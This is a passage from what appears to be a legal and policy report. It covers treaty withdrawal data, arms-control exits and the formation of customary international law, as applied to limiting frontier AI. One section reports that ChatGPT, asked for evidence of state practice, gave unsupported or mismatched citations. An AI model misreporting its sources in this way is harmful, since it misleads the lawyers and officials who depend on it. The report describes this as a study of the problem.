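Finally, law can make a deal harder to reverse at home. A ratified treaty often brings a statute, a licensing office and companies that have adapted to the rules. A government that wants to abandon the treaty may have to repeal the law, fight lawsuits and defend its decision in public, even if its reputation abroad doesn't suffer. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 4 in the year it starts racing. The temptation then falls from 9 to 5, and the δ it needs to keep the deal falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

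A sceptic can argue that a non-binding text could define violations just as well, but the same is not true of assigning penalties, because a pledge gives other states no legal claim and seldom requires a domestic statute. The sceptic's case is stronger when breaking the deal could bring a permanent lead. A domestic loss of 4 matters when the gain from breaking the deal is 9, but hardly at all to a government that thinks it is about to secure such a lead.

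## How often states leave treaties, and what exit clauses change

Most treaties let a party leave, so a government that no longer wants to keep one rarely has to break it. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those among three or more states) between 1945 and 2004 in the records of the United Nations and other bodies that register treaties. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days, although lawyers had long assumed that governments almost never withdrew.

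A few treaties account for many of these withdrawals. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The figure was 14 per cent for treaties from 1945 to 1949, perhaps because states were clearing away outdated agreements.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used a newer dataset from the UN's treaty register, and the totals look quite different.

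| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals of all kinds | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Unilateral exits | Not counted separately | 572 |
| First unilateral exits from a treaty | Not counted separately | 222 |

Helfer counted every formal exit, including many that nobody would call a broken promise. For example, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on child labour automatically leaves up to nine older ones. Schmidt counted only contentious cases, in which one state leaves and the others stay bound. This excluded 858 of the 1,430 withdrawals, including those in which states replaced an old treaty with a new one or ended it together. Schmidt also counted several other ways of joining a treaty as ratifications, such as a new state taking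 over its predecessor's treaties. This probably explains part of the gap between the two ratification totals.

On Schmidt's count there was less than one unilateral exit for every 100 ratifications, across 2,579 treaties.

### Why a low exit rate proves little

States may stay in a treaty because it requires nothing difficult of them. Some treaties mostly record what their members already do, so governments have no reason to leave. A cap on frontier AI would require the leading states to give up something they want, so the average treaty is a poor guide to how long such a cap would last.

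A state can also stay in a treaty and ignore it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It never withdrew, so a count of withdrawals would make the convention look like a success. Schmidt acknowledges that the UN's records do not show when a state stops complying.

Helfer also left out cases in which a state threatened to leave but stayed. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines owed to injured passengers. The threat led airlines to accept higher liability on journeys to, from or through the United States, and the government withdrew its notice before it took effect, once it had got the changes it wanted.

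Neither dataset covers treaties between two states, so both omit most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. They also don't count a treaty's expiry as an exit, and expiry is common. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos (2016) took a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement had a fixed term.

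Finally, an exit rate per member is a poor guide to whether a treaty will last if it depends on two particular members. Suppose an AI treaty would collapse if either the United States or China left, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that both are still members after 20 years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the probability rises to 96 per cent. Both annual rates are low, but only the lower one would make the treaty durable. Helfer's data could not show whether some states leave more often than others.

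### What leaving costs a state

If leaving a treaty damaged a state's other relationships, governments would have a reason to stay even when the treaty no longer suited them. Schmidt tested whether it does by looking at what other states did after each of the 222 first exits. As a sign of another state's willingness to cooperate, Schmidt used the number of treaties it ratified each year that the departing state had already joined.

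The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares how the behaviour of the treaty's remaining members changed with how the behaviour of non-members changed over the same years:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's simplified example, the members' average falls from 1.5 such ratifications to 0.5, a drop of 1, while the non-members' average falls from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference between the two, a drop of 0.5. Without the non-members, one would attribute the members' whole drop to the exit, although half of it would have happened anyway. In the real analysis, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar trade with the departing state and had cooperated with it to a similar degree over the previous four years.

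Remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state over the seven years after its exit, according to the published article. The drop was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Non-members did not change their behaviour. Cooperation had not been falling before the exit, so it is less likely that the exit was just a symptom of relations that had already worsened.

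This is good evidence that leaving a treaty harms the departing state, but the harm is small. The average treaty in the data had about 25 members, and over seven years they made about 29 fewer ratifications alongside the departing state than the 368 expected. A president deciding whether to leave an AI treaty would hardly notice that. The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had many members, and when the exit attracted more attention, so the harm to the United States or China would probably be greater than average.

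Ratifications are also a crude measure, since a fisheries agreement counts as much as an arms treaty. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, too few to say much about them separately. Schmidt therefore looked closely at one case, France's withdrawal in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials not to retaliate, but some of them, along with West German officials, still pushed for harsher terms in the negotiations that followed. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France for several years, but by 1972 ratifications were back to their earlier level.

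States outside NATO mostly kept quiet, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would happily sign an alliance or a non-aggression pact with France. A state that left an AI coalition might likewise find new partners, especially if it had chips or models to offer.

### Leaving organisations, and coming back

States leave international organisations as well as treaties. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver.

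Schmidt concentrated on the first exit from each treaty because of their finding that exits spread. One example is the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia left about a year later. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, considers cascades unlikely because public support for an agreement largely survives an American exit. But that evidence is about voters, and a government whose main rival left an AI treaty would worry about the rival's data centres, whatever its own public thought of the treaty.

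Governments often leave an organisation in order to change it. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO in 1984, and later rejoined both. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of several UN bodies in the 1950s and later returned. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later. Helfer describes exits like the American and Soviet ones as a way to gain influence.

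An organisation can usually recover from a few years without a member. Later work by Schmidt even finds that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty the state left, though it slows reform elsewhere. A limit on AI is harder to restore after a withdrawal. If the United States left for two years, trained a much more capable model and then rejoined, that model would still exist.

### What notice periods do

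An exit clause can set a waiting period as well as a notice period. The waiting period runs from the start of the treaty, or of the state's membership, and the state cannot give notice until it ends.

Finke compared his four months' notice with 86 agreements taken from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). They found that notice periods tend to be longer where members have an incentive to cheat or to free-ride on the others. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports a later finding by Koremenos that waiting periods tend to be longer where a government worries mainly about its own future conduct. An AI treaty would have both problems, because each side would fear that the other might cheat and that its own successors might change their minds. On this evidence, negotiators would normally give it both a long notice period and a long waiting period.

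These findings describe the exit terms negotiators write, but don't show whether long notice periods keep states in treaties. States choose exit terms to suit the problem, so treaties with long notice periods differ from others in many ways. A simple comparison of exit rates couldn't separate the effect of the notice period from the effects of those other differences.

Long notice periods for withdrawal may not put states off joining a treaty. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements existed. Protection against other states leaving suddenly seems to have mattered more to them than their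 own freedom to leave quickly.

States were also more likely to sign an agreement if its exit clause resembled ones they had accepted before. Peacock and colleagues think government lawyers prefer wording they know. Every foreign ministry has seen the "supreme interests" formula and a 12-month notice period, which makes those terms easier to accept. The MIRI draft's duty to dismantle data centres is harder to accept because it is new to all of them.

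Many investment treaties have a clause that continues to protect existing investments after a state exits, but such duties may not deter exit either. In a study of 473 investment treaties, Wu found that states were more likely to end one unilaterally when this clause posed a longer-term threat to investment relations. Wu argues that states use exit as leverage in bargaining. A threat to leave may be more effective when leaving would do more damage, so harsh exit terms may be a poor way to secure a treaty.

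### What happened to security treaties

Arms control is the closest comparison with frontier AI because a state that leaves a treaty may gain a military advantage over those that stay. The table covers four cases of withdrawal, with the Paris Agreement on climate change added because its exit clause was unusually slow.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who left | Notice given | Took effect | Stated reason |
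|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | North Korea | January 2003 | Disputed | American threats and biased inspectors |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States | December 2001 | June 2002 | Missile threats from hostile states and terrorists |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | United States | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russian violations |
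| Ottawa landmine convention | 6 months | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | June to August 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | The threat from Russia |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 1 year, after a 3-year wait | United States | November 2019 | November 2020 | Cost to the American economy |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 1 year | United States | January 2025 | January 2026 | Cost to the American economy |

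**North Korea** twice gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, first in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. According to the ESIL post on Iran, the treaty's exit clause requires notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council. The three-month notice period gave the United States time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. A deal the next year froze its plutonium production until 2002.

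The same notice also helped North Korea leave. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing after all and claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained. Other governments disputed this, and the NPT's members have never agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If an AI treaty lets a state suspend its notice, the treaty should require the full notice period to start again if that state later decides to withdraw.

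**The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could attack without fear of retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew from it because he wanted to build defences against smaller powers. The exit clause had the usual wording on extraordinary events and supreme interests, and his administration cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction without accusing Russia of any breach. Moscow called the withdrawal a mistake but had no legal way to challenge the reasons.

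The United States gave Russia the required six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and within days of the treaty's end it began work on silos for interceptors in Alaska. Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. The exit did not end arms control between the two countries, which had signed a new treaty on warheads during the notice period. Russia's more serious response came well over a decade later, in 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal.

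**The INF Treaty** of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. It also complained that China, which was not a party, had built large numbers of such missiles.

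The notice period did not restrain either side, because the United States suspended its obligations at once, saying Russia was in material breach, and Russia then suspended its own. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. An AI treaty could end the same way. Unless the treaty had its own rules on breach and someone trusted to judge accusations, a state could accuse its rival of secret training runs, give a year's notice, and start its own runs the same week.

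**The Ottawa convention** on anti-personnel mines lost no members for more than 25 years. Then five of Russia's neighbours left within a few months. Russia had never joined, and its invasion of Ukraine had convinced the five that they might need mines to defend their borders. Helfer notes that Article 20 requires a departing state to give "a full explanation of the reasons". This requirement did not stop them, since their parliaments and much of the public agreed with the reasons. Poland has since announced plans to make the mines again.

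Article 20 also has a stricter rule for states at war, whose withdrawal cannot take effect until the war ends. This rule applied to Ukraine, the only country in the region that was fighting, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention. The text has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected. The rule kept Ukraine formally in the convention but had no visible effect on what its army did. A government that believes its survival is at stake will probably treat a duty to dismantle its data centres in the same way, unless other states can enforce it.

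New START shows that a treaty can end without a withdrawal. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its exit clause required three months' notice and the usual statement about supreme interests, but neither side used it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and said it would still respect the limits, but American inspectors could no longer check.

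In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without either having to give a reason or persuade its legislature.

### How the Paris Agreement delayed an exit

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement, a country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and had to wait another year after giving notice to leave. The earliest the United States could give notice was therefore 4 November 2019, and its exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, which Trump lost. His successor, Joe Biden, applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was outside the agreement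 for only 107 days.

The Paris Agreement is the best evidence that exit terms can outlast a government. A state must wait three years after joining before it can give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after that. Those four years are the length of a presidential term, so Trump, who was first elected four days after the agreement came into force, could not complete an exit under its terms before the next election. The delay also meant that Biden could rejoin in 30 days without negotiating.

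But the protection works only once. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the waiting period had expired years before, and the United States was out again in 12 months. To provide lasting protection, an AI treaty would need a recurring waiting period, for instance by allowing notice only in one year out of every five.

Even in 2017, the United States had a quicker way to leave the Paris Agreement, which was to leave the UN's framework convention on climate change. Helfer points out that a state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement. The convention's own waiting period had ended in the 1990s, so the United States could have been out of both by the middle of 2018. Drafters who attach an AI protocol to a broader convention should make sure that leaving the convention takes at least as long as leaving the protocol.

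The delay also kept the United States in the agreement, but it did not stop American policy from changing. Trump said on the day of his announcement that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement, and it stopped paying into the UN's main climate fund. It could do this because the agreement lets each country set its own target and does not oblige it to hit that target. A compute cap would be a firm duty, so a government that ignored it during the waiting period would be in open breach. That would expose the government to countermeasures and lawsuits at home, but it could still do the training that the cap prohibited.

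### If leaving could bring a decisive lead

None of these states expected its exit to put it permanently ahead of its rivals. Missile defences did not protect the United States from Russia's arsenal, and each side could still destroy the other whatever medium-range missiles either had. A state that left could gain something, but its rival had years to respond. The political damage that Schmidt measured also builds up over years, and it deters only a government that expects to need other states' cooperation later.

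North Korea comes closest to a state that left a treaty to gain an advantage it thought decisive. It wanted nuclear weapons to protect the regime from attack, and it accepted isolation and some of the heaviest sanctions in the world to get them. This suggests that diplomatic penalties will not keep a government in a treaty when it thinks its survival is at stake. But this is only one case, and an unusually closed dictatorship may be a poor guide to how the United States or China would behave.

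The NPT also supports a more hopeful reading. It has about 190 parties, and in more than 50 years no other state has announced that it was leaving, although a number of them could have built a bomb. But many of those states had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, and the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would bind the leading states most of all. The closest precedent is a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, which the Soviet Union refused. Records of how long treaties last leave out cases like this, where states thought an agreement too dangerous to sign.

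The speed of an AI breakout would also be new. The United States installed its first missile interceptor in Alaska in 2004, two years after its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, and North Korea took more than three years to go from its second withdrawal announcement to a nuclear test. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could start a prohibited training run the same day.

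## Whose conduct makes custom, and how fast it can form

A customary limit on AI could still restrain a government that had left an AI treaty, but someone would first have to prove that the limit had become custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explain what counts as evidence of a general practice and of *opinio juris*, states' acceptance of that practice as law.

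### Which conduct counts as practice

Ministries, parliaments, courts and even provincial governments can contribute to state practice, though the central government's conduct usually carries more weight. Practice includes statements and laws as well as physical acts. If China protested to the United States about a training run, the protest would count, and so would an American law that licensed the run. Other states must know about the conduct, so a secret government AI project doesn't count until they learn of it.

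When a state's organs disagree, lawyers look at the state's practice as a whole and may give that practice less weight. Greece's Supreme Court ruled that Germany had no immunity from claims over a wartime massacre, but the Greek government refused to enforce the ruling and a special court later took the opposite view. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice, taken as a whole, supported immunity.

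Inaction counts toward custom only if it is deliberate. Most countries have never trained a frontier model because they lack the chips and the money, so their record is not evidence of restraint. The fact that no country has built superintelligence is not evidence of restraint either, since nobody yet knows how to build it.

Companies do nearly all the work on frontier AI, but their conduct is not practice that can create custom. According to the International Law Commission, it matters only if states endorse it or react to it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose to stop training large models for a year, that would not count towards custom, but orders from their governments to stop would.

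Space law offers a possible way round this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, so a private launch is arguably also the state's practice. An AI treaty could include a similar clause.

### When a practice is general, and when it is law

A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. The International Law Commission sets no minimum number of states, but the states should come from different regions and have different interests. Their conduct must also be nearly uniform. In 1951 the International Court of Justice rejected an alleged ten-mile limit on the length of lines that states draw across the mouths of bays, because some states used that limit and others used different ones.

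Violations do not necessarily destroy a rule. If a government exceeded a customary limit on training but claimed an exception for medical research, it would be confirming that the limit existed. It would weaken the rule more by openly denying that there was any such limit.

The law sets no minimum period for custom to form. *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (Scharf, 2014) records that French courts once generally required 40 years and German doctrine 30. The International Law Commission has dropped any such requirement, but it says that some time must pass and that there is no such thing as "instant custom".

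*Opinio juris* depends on why states act. Colombia sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy in Lima and claimed a customary right to decide that he qualified for asylum. In 1950, the International Court of Justice found that earlier grants of asylum had been too inconsistent, and too often a matter of political convenience, to show such a right. Similarly, if ten governments limited training runs because they were short of electricity, their common policy would not be a customary rule.

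The clearest evidence that a state acts from a sense of legal duty is an official statement that the law requires the conduct. The International Law Commission says conduct is also more likely to reflect that sense of duty if it places a heavy burden on the state. Such a burden is a less reliable sign for AI, since a government might accept it only out of fear of the technology.

Obeying a treaty is weak evidence of custom. If the United States and China kept to a treaty's compute cap for 20 years, they might have done so only because they had signed the treaty. It would be stronger evidence if states outside the treaty also followed the cap, or if members applied it in their dealings with outsiders. When nearly every state joins a treaty, there are few outsiders to observe, so it is harder to show that the treaty has become custom, although near-universal membership is itself some evidence.

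Silence can show acceptance if a state knew about a practice, had time to respond and had a reason to object. Suppose the United States began inspecting foreign data centres that use American chips, and for years no host country complained. That would be some evidence that the hosts considered the inspections lawful. Their silence about a training run that a company had hidden would not show acceptance, because they would not have known about it.

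A UN resolution that declares an existing legal duty is better evidence of a customary rule than one that encourages good behaviour. Votes against the resolution, abstentions and statements of disagreement weaken that evidence. Even a unanimous resolution does not prove that a customary rule exists if states do not act accordingly.

### States with more at stake

Some states' conduct matters more than others' in forming custom. The main authority for this is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, a 1969 decision of the International Court of Justice. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed about how to divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted the equidistance method, which draws a boundary equally far from the nearest point on each country's coast. Because Germany's coast curves inwards, its boundaries with the two countries would have met fairly close to shore, leaving Germany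 with a small share.

Germany had never ratified the 1958 convention that contained the equidistance rule. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had since become custom and applied to Germany anyway. The Court replied that a treaty rule could become custom within a short time, but only if state practice, including that of states "whose interests are specially affected", had been "both extensive and virtually uniform".

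The evidence fell well short of establishing a custom, and Germany won. More than half of the roughly 15 boundaries the Court considered involved states that had joined the convention or soon would. Nothing showed that the other states had used equidistance because they felt legally obliged to. The Court also set aside boundaries between coasts that face each other, which it considered a different problem.

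The Court did not define specially affected states. The International Law Commission describes them as states that are particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and calls their participation an "indispensable factor". For a rule on foreign investment, these states include the countries that export capital and those that receive it.

For a rule on training frontier models, the countries whose conduct matters most would include the United States and China. For a rule on chip production, they would also include Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home to the leading maker of chip-making machines. It would be very hard to show a general practice if 150 countries prohibited large training runs but the United States and China openly allowed them. If both adopted the prohibition and others went along with it, a customary rule could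 form much faster.

Many lawyers object that giving more weight to the practice of "specially affected" states hands powerful states a veto over rules meant to restrain them. The International Law Commission tries to answer this by saying that the term does not refer to a state's relative power. That helps in principle, but building frontier AI takes huge amounts of money, electricity and chips, so in practice the states most involved are also among the most powerful.

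From 1961, for example, the UN General Assembly passed a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal, many of them over the opposition of nuclear powers and their allies. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that no customary ban on the weapons as such had emerged, citing the votes against the resolutions and the policy of deterrence that a number of states still followed.

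Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented, reasoning that if a weapon could destroy all of humanity, its use would affect every state equally, whoever owned it. The same argument could be made about superintelligence, and it seems fair, because if an uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone in Barbados, Barbados has as much at stake as the United States. But Shahabuddeen's argument did not persuade the majority, and applying it to AI would not change the fact that the countries able to build such systems were behaving as though no ban existed.

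### Whether custom can form almost at once

If a customary rule needed 40 years to form, it would probably come too late for AI. Some lawyers think custom can form much faster, and their favourite example is outer space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. It passed over many countries without their permission, and none of them protested. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles saying that all states were free to explore space and that none could claim territory there. Most of these principles went into the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

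Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, proposed the most radical theory of how custom forms in 1965. Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, breaks it into three claims: custom consists only of *opinio juris*, it can therefore form instantly, and a UN resolution, though not binding in itself, can be the evidence that it has formed. Under this theory, a ban on superintelligence would become law as soon as every government sincerely accepted it as law.

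The International Law Commission calls a belief about the law without supporting practice "mere aspiration", and Mejía-Lemos also finds that established practice doesn't support a one-element theory, in which belief alone makes custom. The theory has some appeal, because states make international law by consent, and it seems odd to make them wait if they have all consented. But governments vote for resolutions for many reasons, and their later conduct is often the best evidence of whether they meant their votes.

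Under this theory, a limit on AI would also be easy to lose. If shared belief is enough to create a rule, governments could abolish it just as quickly by changing their minds.

Cheng did not think the space resolutions had created instant custom, and he concluded that they did not bind UN members. The 1963 declaration states only that countries "should be guided by" its principles, which is weak wording for a legal duty. Cheng thought the ban on claiming territory might become custom in time if UN members, including both superpowers, kept to it.

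Scharf, an American law professor, has a more moderate theory. He keeps both elements but argues that in a period of fundamental change, a rule can form faster and with much less practice than usual. He calls such a period a "Grotian moment", after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch scholar of international law. UN resolutions and court judgments matter more at these times because they can confirm a rule that states have only just begun to follow.

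He gives four main examples:

- The principles of the Nuremberg trials, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1946, about a year after the war ended.
- Coastal states' rights to the seabed off their shores. President Truman claimed these for the United States in 1945, and half of the world's coastal states had made similar claims within five years.
- The early rules on outer space, based on a few dozen flights by two countries.
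- Liability for war crimes in civil wars, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recognised in 1995.

Scharf's book also covers two rules that failed to form. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 might have established a right to intervene for humanitarian reasons, but the main governments involved then called it an exceptional case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many states seemed to accept a wider right to use force against terrorists abroad, until the International Court of Justice objected. Scharf warns that it is easy to see turning points that aren't there.

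The space rules support this theory better than Cheng's, but some support it more strongly than others. By 1963, satellites had been flying over other countries for six years and nobody had objected, which counts as state practice. The ban on claiming territory had much less practice behind it, because nobody could reach the Moon yet. It is also hard to tell how much of the later compliance was due to custom, since the 1967 treaty soon required the same conduct. *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law* (Lee and Freeland, 2003) still described the legal effect of the declarations as somewhat controversial.

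Custom for space did not keep forming at its early speed, either. Sandler (2025) finds in *Governing Outer Space* that attempts to develop it have not produced a coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding.

AI has some of the features of a Grotian moment, including rapid technological change and few existing rules. But most of the rules that formed quickly required little of the states that mattered. Free passage in space let both superpowers fly their satellites, and the seabed rule gave every coastal state something valuable. The Nuremberg principles were more demanding, but the first people tried under them came from a defeated country. A limit on frontier AI would require the leading states to give up something they want and can already build, and none of these examples shows custom forming quickly under those conditions.

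### What happened with cyber operations

The closest technological comparison is hacking by governments. UN experts first discussed it in 2004, but according to Global Partners Digital (2020), no UN group explicitly agreed that international law applied to cyberspace until 2013. That agreement left open what the law required in particular cases.

Most customary rules are older than computers. Pomson (2023), in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, argues that lawyers who want to apply such a rule to a new activity must examine the practice that created it and ask whether the new activity differs significantly from that practice. If it does, the old practice is not evidence of a rule for the new activity, even if the old rule's purpose seems to fit.

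The argument relies on how international judges have treated past cases. In 1927 France and Turkey disputed whether Turkey could prosecute a French officer after two ships collided. The court ignored incidents that involved only one ship, because they raised no question of which country had jurisdiction. In 2012 Italy argued that Germany had no immunity from claims over wartime atrocities on Italian soil, since states can often be sued over injuries they cause in another country. The International Court of Justice considered only injuries that armed forces had caused during a conflict, and ignored ordinary accidents.

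Pomson applies this to blockades. A navy enforcing a blockade can capture a ship that tries to get through, but nobody can capture a packet of data in the same sense. Ships must also change course to avoid a blockade, while internet traffic usually finds another route without the user noticing. The old law on naval blockades therefore does not show that a "cyber blockade" is lawful. But a government can announce a naval blockade by email, because governments have always used whatever means of communication they had.

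Many scholars don't accept such a strict test. They think lawyers can interpret a customary rule in light of its purpose, much as they interpret a treaty, and they worry that custom would otherwise never keep up with technology. Pomson replies that states can write a treaty if they want new rules. That is fair in principle, but less helpful when the states that matter most won't agree to one.

The strict test would also make it harder to extend the 1949 ruling on mines in Albanian waters to dangerous AI. A mine is dangerous as soon as someone lays it, whereas a training run may not harm anyone until much later, if at all. A judge who followed Pomson might well call that a significant difference.

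Governments can publish what they think the law requires, so that nobody has to guess it from their conduct. Many have done so for cyber operations. Visek (2025), a senior State Department lawyer, says in the speech *International Law and Cyberspace* that the United States has considered international law, including custom, applicable to cyberspace since the 1990s. A statement like this is direct evidence of *opinio juris*.

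When Pomson wrote, most published positions came from Western countries, and he knew of no detailed one from an African state. The African Union filled part of that gap with a common position in 2024. Publishing more positions doesn't create a rule if they conflict, as the existing ones do. Some states say that a cyber operation counts as an "attack" under the laws of war only if it causes physical damage, injury or death, while others include the loss of a system's functions or even the deletion of data.

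Collecting the views of nearly 200 governments is slow, and language models might help. Deeks and Hollis, two American law professors, tested this by asking ChatGPT and Meta AI about a range of customary rules, which took less than 40 minutes in total. The models did well on familiar subjects. They correctly said that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty, and ChatGPT explained the difference between a few objecting states and a general lack of agreement.

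The models did much worse when Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, then wrote that it had no evidence of this. When asked what countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America thought about a state's responsibility for armed groups it controls, it cited a single report for all of them, which was about equal treatment for gay and transgender people in Africa. Deeks and Hollis recommend treating a model like a student researcher whose work a lawyer must check.

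Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if courts and ministries came to rely on the models, a government could publish large amounts of text to make its preferred rule look widely accepted. Deeks and Hollis consider this a serious risk.

### Why AI is a difficult subject for custom

A practice has to consist of a particular act that states repeat. Over a century, states can refuse many times to prosecute foreign presidents, and each refusal is recognisably the same act. With limits on frontier AI, it is less clear what act states would be repeating, because the models, training methods and amounts of compute all change within months.

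Suppose states began limiting training runs to 10²⁷ operations, and the practice took ten years to become custom. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would by then be about 59,000 times looser, and the new customary rule would no longer restrain anyone.

Governments could keep lowering the number instead, but then no single number would have a long record of use. They would probably also lower it at different speeds. One might require licenses for training runs above 10²⁶ operations and another for those above 10²⁵, much as states once drew lines of different lengths across their bays.

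Older law suggests that custom copes better with broad rules than with exact measures:

| Subject | Broad rule | Exact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Coastal states' rights to its resources became custom within about 20 years | Equidistance had not become custom by 1969 |
| Outer space | States quickly accepted free passage for satellites | States still have not agreed at what height space begins |
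| Coastal waters | States have long accepted that a coastal state controls a belt of sea | States disagreed for decades over its width before most settled on 12 nautical miles |

A rule such as "keep human control over AI" therefore has a better chance than a compute cap. The same wording could apply to a chatbot in 2026 and a very different system in 2036. Space law offers some encouragement. When the General Assembly declared in 1963 that no state could claim any part of space, no satellite had yet reached geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator. In 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the stretches of that orbit above them. Other states rejected the claims, partly because the broad ban already covered that orbit.

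Governments can agree to "keep human control" while doing quite different things. One may require a person to approve every important decision an AI system makes, while another may require only that someone can switch it off. If their conduct differs too much, there is no consistent practice and so no custom. If a rule does form, it may cover only what they all already do, which could be very little.

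A rule about procedure might work better than either. States could make developers test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and warn other governments if the tests found any. The tests would change, but with each release governments could repeat recognisably the same practice, and others could see whether they had. Such a rule could become custom fairly quickly if the United States and China both followed it and said the law required it. It would forbid releasing a model untested or keeping its dangers secret, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

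## What states and AI companies have said and done about frontier AI

No government appears to have limited its own companies' frontier training because it thought international law required it to. But governments have said and done a good deal about AI since 2023, and some of that could be the beginning of a customary rule. This conduct supports a limit on frontier development only if it concerns building models and states treat it as a legal duty.

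### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention would be the first binding treaty on AI, so it is a good guide to what governments have been willing to accept in law. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). A company could therefore train a model with 10²⁸ operations and keep it in the laboratory without coming under most of the treaty. The parties would still have to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

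The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, thinks the text has so many caveats that it may be hard to enforce. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

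Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway chose to apply them directly and Ukraine chose other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The European Union will apply the principles through its own AI Act.

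Article 16 is the closest thing to a limit in the convention. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but a government that did so and decided against a ban would have complied. The article also requires testing before first use, but only "where appropriate".

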